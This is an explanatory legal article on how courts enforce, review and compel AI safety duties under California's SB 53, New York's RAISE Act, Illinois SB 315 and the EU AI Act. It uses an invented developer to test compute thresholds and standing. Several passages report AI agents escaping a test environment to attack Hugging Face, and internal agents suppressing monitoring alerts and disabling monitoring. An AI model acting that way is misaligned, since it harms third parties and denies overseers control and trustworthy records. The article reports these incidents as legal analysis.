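# AI safety obligations in court: how judges enforce them, review the technical standards behind them, and strike down or compel government action

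## What a court can do with an AI safety duty

An AI safety obligation is a legal duty on a company to limit the dangers of the AI systems it builds. Some of these duties require specific conduct, such as testing a system for dangerous abilities or reporting an accident to the state. Others apply only when a company uses more than a set amount of computation to train a system. A stricter law could forbid exceeding that amount. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The European Union has its AI Act.

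A company that ignores an AI safety duty may be taken to court, and so may a government that wrote the duty badly or failed to enforce it. Courts can enforce a duty against a developer, review a government agency's decision, strike down a law, or compel a government to act. Who sues whom and what the judge can order differ across these four kinds of case.

### Enforcing, reviewing, striking down, compelling

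A court's most familiar role is to enforce the duty. A person, a company or a public prosecutor sues whoever broke it, and the judge can order the defendant to pay money, to stop, or to put things right. In a February 2026 housing case, for example, the California Department of Justice, which the state's attorney general runs, announced a settlement with a property management company in Redding for violating the state's Tenant Protection Act. If the case had gone to judgment, the judge could have issued an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Injunctions normally come at the end of a case, but a judge can grant a preliminary injunction earlier if the plaintiff (the side that sues) looks likely to win and would suffer lasting harm by waiting. A defendant who disobeys an injunction risks fines or even jail for contempt of court.

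The same attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on 16 November 2026, and his demands give a fair idea of what a judge can order. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants the company to stop the practices he calls unlawful, end what he calls a public nuisance (an interference with rights that a whole community shares), return any money it obtained improperly and give up the profits. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is very little for a company of this size. If it counted each person the company allegedly misled, the total could be enormous. Either way, an order to change how it tests its models would probably cost OpenAI more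 than the penalties.

To bring such a case, a plaintiff needs a cause of action, a legal ground that allows that person to bring that claim. Legislators can grant one broadly or narrowly, and the package of Californian child-safety laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 does both. Under Senate Bill 1119, or "Adam's Law", a child harmed by a companion chatbot can sue the operator, as Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* (2026) explains. Under Assembly Bill 1709, which deals with social media, only the attorney general or a local public prosecutor can sue. A plaintiff also needs standing, a connection to the harm that is close enough for the court to hear the claim. Someone who disapproves of a chatbot but has never used it usually lacks standing.

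When a court reviews an agency's decision, the government is the defendant. An agency is a public body, such as an environmental regulator, that makes rules and individual decisions under powers the legislature gave it. People or companies harmed by a decision can ask a court to check whether it was lawful, which is called judicial review. The judge normally asks whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the right procedure and gave reasons that fit its evidence, not whether he or she would have made the same decision. If the agency failed on any of these points, the judge cancels the decision or sends it back for the agency to reconsider. California brought such a suit over funding restrictions from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, and claimed victory in April 2026 when the federal government dropped its appeal. In an AI case, the plaintiff could as easily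 be a developer that thinks a regulator is too strict as a safety group that thinks it is too lax.

Courts can also review the law itself. The challenger sues the officials who enforce the law and argues that the law conflicts with a higher one, usually a constitution or, in the United States, a federal statute that displaces state law. A judge who agrees bars the officials from enforcing all or part of the law. Gun laws are often challenged this way. *DOJ launches lawsuit over California's Glock ban after warning* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports a federal government challenge to California's ban on Glock pistols. By then, the Supreme Court had struck down a Hawaii gun law by six votes to three. In AI, the developer xAI has challenged a California law on disclosing training data. A district court denied the company an injunction, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*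 covers xAI's appeal.

When officials fail to act, a plaintiff can ask a court to compel them, but must show that the law requires them to act. A judge who agrees can order them to act, often by a set date, but will rarely dictate what they decide. California law, for example, requires every city to plan for new housing. In March 2026 the state reached an agreement with the city of Hollister on complying with that law. Cities make such agreements in large part because a court could order them to comply.

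### Why AI duties are hard to judge

AI safety duties are harder for judges than most technical disputes, such as those over drugs, bridges and patents, and the first difficulty is the wording. California's main frontier law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). Much of it depends on the phrase "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that one of three kinds of incident will kill or seriously injure 50 or more people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents are expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; serious crimes or cyberattacks that a system carries out on its own; and escape from the control of developers or users. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an Argentine newspaper's guide to the law, lists these elements. A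 judge may have to decide how good help must be before it is "expert-level", or when a program has escaped anyone's control.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much depends on such definitions. OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that use software tools and carry out tasks with little human direction, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out, and according to California's complaint, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days. The state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), though most people would call it losing control of a program.

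Judges also have few settled standards for frontier AI, nothing like the building code they can consult when a wall collapses. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains why California left the matter open. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench methods that do not work, while delay leaves the public exposed. The state therefore relied on developers, who hold much of the expertise, to design their own ways of managing risk and publish the evidence, and it gave public bodies the job of checking. It still has to settle questions such as how much detail the developers' documents need. Courts will therefore often judge a developer against a text it wrote itself, which gives developers a reason to promise little.

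Most of the harm at issue has not happened yet. The Hugging Face attackers reached five customer datasets, a real but fairly small injury. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state is worried about attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and financial institutions. Many laws let people sue only after they have been hurt. A child who sues under Adam's Law, for example, must show actual harm, which means a loss of more than $1,000 if the harm is financial and "serious emotional distress" if it is emotional. Lawyers who spoke to the trade press about suing before a disaster seem to have been doubtful, judging by the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, which continues "Not So Fast". Courts do sometimes act before harm occurs, as when a judge stops a man from storing explosives beside a school. But people know roughly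 how explosives behave, and there is no agreed estimate of the chance that next year's AI model will cause a disaster.

The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to his investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had made only 27 public. His office complains in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that the company has not answered its "detailed questions". OpenAI replies that it has dealt constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. No judge has tested either account, but the logs, the test results and the engineers who can interpret them are plainly all inside the company. Courts can force a defendant to hand over documents, which helps a plaintiff who knows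 what to ask for.

Even the developer's records may be incomplete. According to Bonta's complaint, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A judge who orders a company to produce its logs usually assumes that the monitored system did not alter them.

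### The position in December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, no court had decided by early December 2026 whether a defendant had broken a frontier-safety statute. Several suits were under way, and the best known rest on older, broader law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California is suing for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Nonprofit groups suing five developers to halt work on the most advanced models also rely on California's unfair-practices law, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, which also mentions pending cases by Florida and a group of eight other states. Florida's case concerns deceptive practices and the concealment of risks, according to its Attorney General's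 Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Plaintiffs probably choose the older law because it is broad. A plaintiff alleging unfair practices, for example, does not have to prove a risk to 50 lives.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

Many of the newer statutes impose duties only above a compute threshold, which is a set number of training operations. A model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, developers repeatedly feed it text or images, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations, and training compute is the total number of them. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The European Union's is 10²⁵, a tenth as many.

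Legislators have practical reasons to like a threshold based on training computation. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, from the number of chips and the days it plans to run them, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. Computation also tracks cost, so the threshold covers a few rich companies and exempts most universities and start-ups. But it is a crude measure of danger, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with less computation, and a large model may be harmless.

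According to La Nación's guide, SB 53 counts compute cumulatively, including what a developer later uses to adjust and modify the model, and it covers developers that have only begun to train a model above the compute threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue have additional duties.

### An invented case

An invented case will serve as a running example. A developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model for 90 days on 40,000 accelerators, which are chips specialised for this work. Its safety framework, a public document stating how it will test for and limit severe risks, promised that an outside organisation would evaluate the model. The developer skips the evaluation and prepares to release the model in California and the European Union, but nobody has been harmed.

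Its revenue is four times California's line for the additional duties. The compute takes a little arithmetic. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at its rated speed, which is about right for an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator. Then:

40,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

Chips average less than their rated speed because they spend time waiting for data and for other chips. If these chips averaged 40 percent of their rated speed, the run used about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and crossed California's threshold. At 30 percent it used 9.3 × 10²⁵ and fell just short, though about 7 × 10²⁴ operations of later adjustment would bring the total over the threshold. Without that adjustment, the run reaches the threshold at 32 percent. The run is well above the European threshold at any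 of these rates, but a California case could depend entirely on a utilisation rate that only the developer has measured.

These facts could lead to all four kinds of lawsuit. California's attorney general could sue the developer over the missing evaluation. If a regulator ordered the developer to hold the model back, the developer could ask a court to review the order, or challenge the underlying statute as a violation of its freedom of speech because the statute requires it to publish information. If the regulator did nothing, a citizens' group might try to make it act by suing. In the attorney general's suit, the developer will argue that a statement on its website was never a legal obligation, and the attorney general would have to overcome that argument before a judge considers the chips.

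## Deciding whether a commitment is legally binding

The developer's argument would have been strong in 2024, when safety frameworks were voluntary. Today a judge has to decide, in order, whether a legal text backs the promise, whether it applies to this developer, whether the duty is definite enough to apply to the facts, and whether the text names a consequence for breaking it. If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the case usually ends there. A judge can still interpret a vague duty, and other statutes may supply a missing penalty.

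A legal text is one that somebody with the power to make law has adopted, such as a statute or a regulation issued under it. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, so it binds nobody. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

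Some sentences in an enacted statute are not legally binding. California's *SB 53* (2025) opens with findings, including that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". A plaintiff cannot sue on a finding, though a judge may use it to interpret the rest of the statute. The binding duties come later and use the word "shall". Disclosures beyond the minimum are "encouraged, but not required".

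### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 puts its heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The hypothetical developer meets the revenue test, but it is less clear that its training run crossed the compute threshold.

The definition of a frontier developer may help the attorney general. It covers a person who has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power. If planning documents show that the company was aiming for 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the attorney general can argue that the law covered it from the first day of training, even if the chips then underperformed. The developer can reply that the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that on the lower estimate its model was not.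 A judge would probably side with the attorney general, because otherwise the words "intends to use" would have almost no effect.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The company chooses the approach, so it could cover the last topic by writing that it hires outside evaluators when it sees fit, which promises almost nothing. The hypothetical developer, however, promised an actual evaluation. Because SB 53 lists failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" among the violations, the argument that a website statement creates no obligation fails in California.

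The hypothetical developer could have changed its promise before breaking it. SB 53 lets a company modify its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The statute has no rule against weakening a framework and no provision for a company that changes its framework after violating it. A large developer must also publish a report by the day it releases a model, summarising, among other things, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If this developer released its model, it would have to admit publicly that no outside evaluators were involved, or break the law a second time by lying.

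SB 53 is weaker for smaller companies. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a model above the threshold must still publish a basic report on each release and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the act's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so anyone who wanted to enforce the smaller company's legal duties would need another statute.

### The other three statutes

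New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53. The European Union's AI Act imposes its duties regardless of what a company has promised. The table shows how each law applies to the hypothetical developer as of December 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | More than 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Same figures; model developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same figures | Placing a model on the EU market; heavier duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test |
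| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a framework; report on each release; report incidents within 15 days | As California, but incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | As New York, plus an annual independent audit | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; heavier duties: evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
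| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 |
| **The invented developer** | Covered if its chips averaged about 32 percent of rated speed, and perhaps if it only planned to cross the line; the skipped evaluation breaks its framework | Not yet; from January, if the model reaches New York | Not yet; the skipped evaluation would matter only from 2028 | Covered on release at any realistic chip speed; must evaluate the model, though not through an outsider |

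The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release their models nationwide. That is mostly right, but the differences would matter in litigation. Illinois dropped the words "intends to use" from its definition of a frontier developer, so it would be harder there to use planning documents to argue that a company is covered. The New York bill that the State Senate considered in January (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A thin framework might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's.

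New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). From then on, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Illinois has the same rule from the same day. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the Illinois act gives the state's emergency agency no express power to reject a complete one, so the requirement appears weaker than a licence.

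The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual audit. Starting in 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, reports whether the company has substantially complied, and explains every material deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from disclosure to independent verification. The auditor must check the company's compliance but is not required to test the model. Still, an auditor who found that a company had skipped a promised evaluation would have to report it, and the attorney general could read about it on the company's website.

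Cooley groups parts of the AI Act with the American laws as rules on assessing and disclosing risk. For the most capable models, the AI Act goes further. It applies in every EU member state without national legislation. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. It must then assess and mitigate the risks, even if it never promised to.

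The act does not require the developer to hire outside evaluators. The code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025 expects outside evaluation in many cases, but signing it is voluntary. In Europe, the missing evaluation would therefore matter mainly as evidence that the developer had tested its model badly.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed an accord on AI. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but most people call it the White House Accord. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator,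 and an independent committee of the board.

The Accord addresses particular companies, and some of its promises are definite enough for a judge to apply. A judge could determine, for example, whether a company has the promised board committee. Other parts are looser. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The bigger problem is that Congress did not pass the Accord and no agency adopted it as a rule, so no law stands behind it. It does not read like a contract either, since the government gives nothing in return. The signatories seem to have understood this, because the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants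 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "police yourselves".

A company that dismisses its outside auditor next year has no legal liability under the Accord, but a large developer without an auditor in Illinois in 2028 will be breaking the law.

The Accord could still acquire legal force indirectly. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and six of the largest companies in the field have signed a list. If a company copies the four layers into its framework, it must comply with them in California. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against copying them.

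### When a broken promise becomes deception

In a state with no frontier AI statute, the attorney general would rely on consumer law, as Florida has done against OpenAI. That law prohibits misleading people, and breaking a promise is not always misleading. A company that sincerely planned an outside evaluation and later ran out of time told the truth when it made the promise. It starts to mislead customers when its managers decide to skip the evaluation but leave the promise on its website, where customers continue to rely on it. The hypothetical developer's internal emails would probably show when its managers made that decision.

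The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, has applied this reasoning to privacy policies for more than twenty years. No general federal law required Facebook to offer the privacy controls it advertised, but in 2011 the Commission alleged that the company had told users they could keep information private and then shared it anyway. Facebook accepted an order to stop such practices, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order.

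A company can also be sued over statements about its conduct, not just its products. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a Californian sued Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that these were commercial speech, so the suit could go ahead under the state's consumer laws. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. Safety frameworks look similar, since developers write them partly to reassure customers, although a developer would argue that its framework was a contribution to public debate protected by the First Amendment.

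Vague promises carry much less legal risk for the company. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out a suit by investors who had relied on a health insurer's general statements about its commitment to compliance, because the judges found the statements too generic to mislead anyone. A court would treat "We take safety seriously" the same way, but probably not the more specific "An outside organisation will evaluate this model".

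SB 53 has its own deception rule. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large frontier developer may not mislead people about its compliance with its framework. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Because it also covers statements about matters outside the framework, a company could break it by claiming to follow the Accord's four layers while ignoring them.

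### Treaties and other international promises

Governments make voluntary promises too. Twenty-eight signatories endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and MeriTalk reports that the later New Delhi Declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". These are political statements that no court can enforce. A treaty, however, binds the countries that ratify it, meaning those that formally accept it after signing. Whether a judge can apply it to a company in one of those countries depends on that country's constitution.

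In the United States, a judge can apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning it has the force of law without a further act of Congress. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States violated a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate, and that their cases had to be reviewed. José Medellín, on death row in Texas, asked for that review, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority read those words as a promise of future political action, not an instruction to judges. President George W. Bush had told state courts to obey the ruling, but the majority held that a president cannot turn a treaty that is not self-executing into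 domestic law by himself. A president's signature on the White House Accord is unlikely to make it domestic law either.

Some treaties pass the test, such as the Warsaw Convention on air travel. American judges have long applied it directly to airlines because it sets out when a carrier is liable to a passenger and leaves Congress nothing essential to add.

When a treaty is not self-executing, Congress has to pass implementing legislation, and courts then interpret that statute. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention for spreading chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, and six held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover a local assault, which is normally a matter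 for the states. An implementing law that copies broad treaty language may therefore cover less than its words suggest.

Britain has a simpler rule. A treaty gives nobody rights or duties in a British court until Parliament passes a statute that creates them, because the government makes treaties but only Parliament makes law. The United Kingdom ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1951, but people could not sue on it directly in British courts until the Human Rights Act took effect in 2000. Before then, judges could use it to resolve an ambiguity in a statute but not to override one.

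Dutch judges have more freedom. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions that by their content can bind everyone take effect once the government publishes them, and they prevail over conflicting statutes. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court applied the World Health Organization's tobacco convention this way, after a non-smokers' group sued over the government's exemption of small cafés from the smoking ban. The court held that the duty to protect people from smoke in indoor public places was unconditional and precise enough to apply, and it set the exemption aside. The defendant was the state, and the judgment did not make any café owner liable under the treaty itself.

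The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the closest thing to an AI treaty in force. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, to enter into force. By the middle of 2025, more than a dozen governments had signed and none had ratified. A signature alone gives a judge nothing to enforce, so the Council's current list of ratifications is the first thing to check before relying on the convention.

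Ratifying the convention would change little for a developer in court. Each country promises to adopt "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" and has considerable choice over how to deal with private companies. An American judge would almost certainly find that language non-self-executing, and a British judge would wait for a statute. Even a Dutch judge would struggle to find an unconditional rule in it. The convention also does not limit training compute.

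### What a cap on training compute would need

Neither the four statutes nor any treaty currently caps training compute. SB 53 lets a developer use ten times the law's threshold as long as it completes the required paperwork. Suppose governments agreed on a limit of 10²⁶ operations, and the invented developer's run used 1.2 × 10²⁶.

Much would depend on whom the treaty addressed. "Each party shall ensure that no company exceeds the limit" is an obligation on governments. If the United States ratified a treaty with that wording and Congress did nothing, an American judge would most likely dismiss a suit against a developer that exceeded the limit. "No person shall train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations" is closer to the airline treaty, but the Senate could still consent on condition that the treaty is not self-executing, as it did with the main UN treaty on civil and political rights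 in 1992. In Britain, neither wording would be enough without a statute. A Dutch court might apply either against a government that licensed a larger training run, but would be much less willing to punish a company without national legislation. Implementing statutes are safer almost everywhere, and they would also have to specify who can sue and what a judge can order.

A cap also has to define what it counts. SB 53's cumulative count is a start, but the law refers to "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The invented developer's run, at 30 percent of rated speed, comes to 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which is legal under the cap. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout and the same utilisation, the same chips would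 have performed about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations over the same 90 days, nearly twice the limit. A treaty would have to fix the precision, or a conversion rate between precisions, for judges in different countries to reach the same answer about the same run.

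## Finding who may sue and what they can ask for

SB 53 probably binds the hypothetical developer, but very few people can sue over the skipped evaluation. A claimant needs a cause of action and whatever connection to the harm it requires, and can ask only for the remedies it provides. Public prosecutors usually meet these conditions easily, but a campaign group may not, even when the developer has plainly broken the law.

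### Public enforcers in the United States

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and does not have to show that anyone suffered harm. The penalty applies to a large developer that breaks its own framework, misleads people about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or fails to publish a required document.

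That clause provides only for money. To have a judge order the hypothetical developer to carry out the evaluation before release, Bonta would have to add a claim under another law, most likely the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which allows injunctions.

New York and Illinois also leave enforcement to their attorneys general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's legislature originally set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also makes a missing audit a punishable violation.

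Attorneys general who rely on older consumer law are asking for orders that no frontier statute offers. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, as Hindustan Times reported. Eight other states want penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

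Federal agencies have less authority because Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to stop a deceptive practice, but it can usually seek civil penalties only from a company that has broken an existing order or rule. The Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the Commission could not use its main injunction power to recover consumers' money.

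When a developer sells shares to the public, the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue over false safety claims in the developer's registration statement, and so can investors who bought the shares and lost money. Anthropic amended its registration statement in November 2026, according to the nonprofit Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*.

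### Borrowing a breach of SB 53

California's UCL may let other people sue, because courts have long read its ban on "unlawful" business practices to cover violations of other statutes. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue shops for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute banning those sales gave it no right to sue. District attorneys and the city attorneys of large cities can also bring UCL cases.

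A developer would answer that the legislature reserved enforcement of SB 53 for the attorney general. The text gives that argument limited support, since the phrase "brought only by the Attorney General" describes a suit to recover the civil penalty. SB 53 has no clause barring private suits, and its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". When California's legislators wanted to block borrowing from the state's consumer privacy act, they provided that nothing in it can serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law.

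The California Supreme Court took a similar view in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Congress had repealed the private right to sue under a federal law on savings accounts but had left state law in place, and the court allowed customers to borrow the federal rules through the UCL. On that reasoning, a private plaintiff could probably borrow SB 53 to get an injunction, though as far as public reporting shows, no court has ruled on the question. Borrowing would matter most against smaller developers, which SB 53's penalty clause does not cover.

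The same approach would be harder in New York, where the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), a dispute over furniture-protection plans, New York's highest court held that violating a statute that has no private right of action was not enough, by itself, for a claim under the state's general consumer law. Illinois has the same clause as the RAISE Act.

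### Campaign groups and harm that has not happened

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which limits private plaintiffs to those who have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the practice. A campaign group worried about a future disaster may not have lost any money or property.

In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.*, Justice Evans (2023) explained for a unanimous court how a group can meet that test. Aetna, a health insurer, had adopted a policy to discourage doctors in its network from referring patients outside it. The association, which represents more than 37,000 doctors, estimated that its staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide for members and asking state regulators to act. The staff were salaried, so the association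 paid no extra wages, but the court held that it lost the value of the work they would otherwise have done.

The rule applies only if the group had a genuine mission before the dispute, the practice threatens that mission, and the costs are separate from the costs of suing. An AI safety group founded in 2020 could qualify if its staff put aside other projects to warn hospitals about the invented developer's model, but a group that lawyers founded last month to bring the case could not. The nonprofits suing five developers also claim to have diverted resources from planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

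Federal courts are much stricter. The Constitution limits them to real disputes, so a plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete and either actual or imminent, trace it to the defendant's conduct, and show that a court order would probably fix it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law that expanded surveillance of foreigners abroad. They feared that the government would intercept their calls with clients and sources, and some had paid to travel to meet those people in person. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four, holding that a future harm must be "certainly impending" and that their fear depended on a series of guesses about what officials and judges would do. It also held that the travel spending did not give them standing, because they had spent the money to avoid a speculative harm.

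A plaintiff suing the hypothetical developer in federal court would have to rely on a longer chain of guesses. The model would have to help an attacker or escape control, the company's other safeguards would have to fail, and the damage would have to reach this particular plaintiff. The plaintiff would also need to show that the outside evaluators would probably have caught the problem. The Court acknowledged in a *Clapper* footnote that a "substantial risk" of harm had sometimes been enough for standing, and a plaintiff with good evidence about a specific system might rely on that. A hospital that the developer's agents had already attacked would have a much better case than a worried citizen.

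In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court also ruled out most claims based on diverted resources. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's looser rules on mifepristone, a drug they did not prescribe. The associations had spent money on studies and petitions, but all nine justices held that an organisation cannot gain standing by spending money to gather information and campaign against a policy. They kept *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), which let a housing charity sue a landlord, but limited it to cases where the defendant directly interferes with a group's own services.

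A developer can argue that the Californian test has become stricter too. Evans found *Havens* and the lower-court rulings that followed it persuasive, and the doctors' association had spent its time on much the same activities that the Supreme Court found insufficient a year later. Proposition 64 also took its injury requirement from federal law.

But Evans first relied on the state's own precedents, including *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), in which shoppers had bought locks falsely labelled as American-made. Trial judges in California must follow the *Aetna* decision until the state Supreme Court changes it. Moving such a case to federal court would not help the developer much either, because a federal judge who found no standing would normally have to send it back.

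Even if Congress let anyone sue, plaintiffs in federal court would still have to show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses. In the majority's view, the rest had suffered no concrete harm, even though they had a right under the statute.

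### People with losses of their own

People already harmed by an AI system have little trouble establishing standing. Victims and their families filed seven product-liability cases against OpenAI in November 2025 (Batt and Dinçer, 2025, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). Such plaintiffs can seek compensation, which the caps on penalties do not limit, but they must prove that the product or the company's carelessness caused the harm. Under New York's act, a developer can still blame someone else, such as the person who misused the model.

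Under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, a company can sue a competitor whose false claims cost it sales or damaged its reputation. Suppose a smaller laboratory paid for an outside evaluation and then lost a hospital contract to the invented developer, whose salespeople had promised the hospital the same thing. The laboratory could seek damages, the developer's profits and an injunction. Under the UCL, it could seek the injunction but not its lost profits, because restitution only returns money or property that belonged to the plaintiff.

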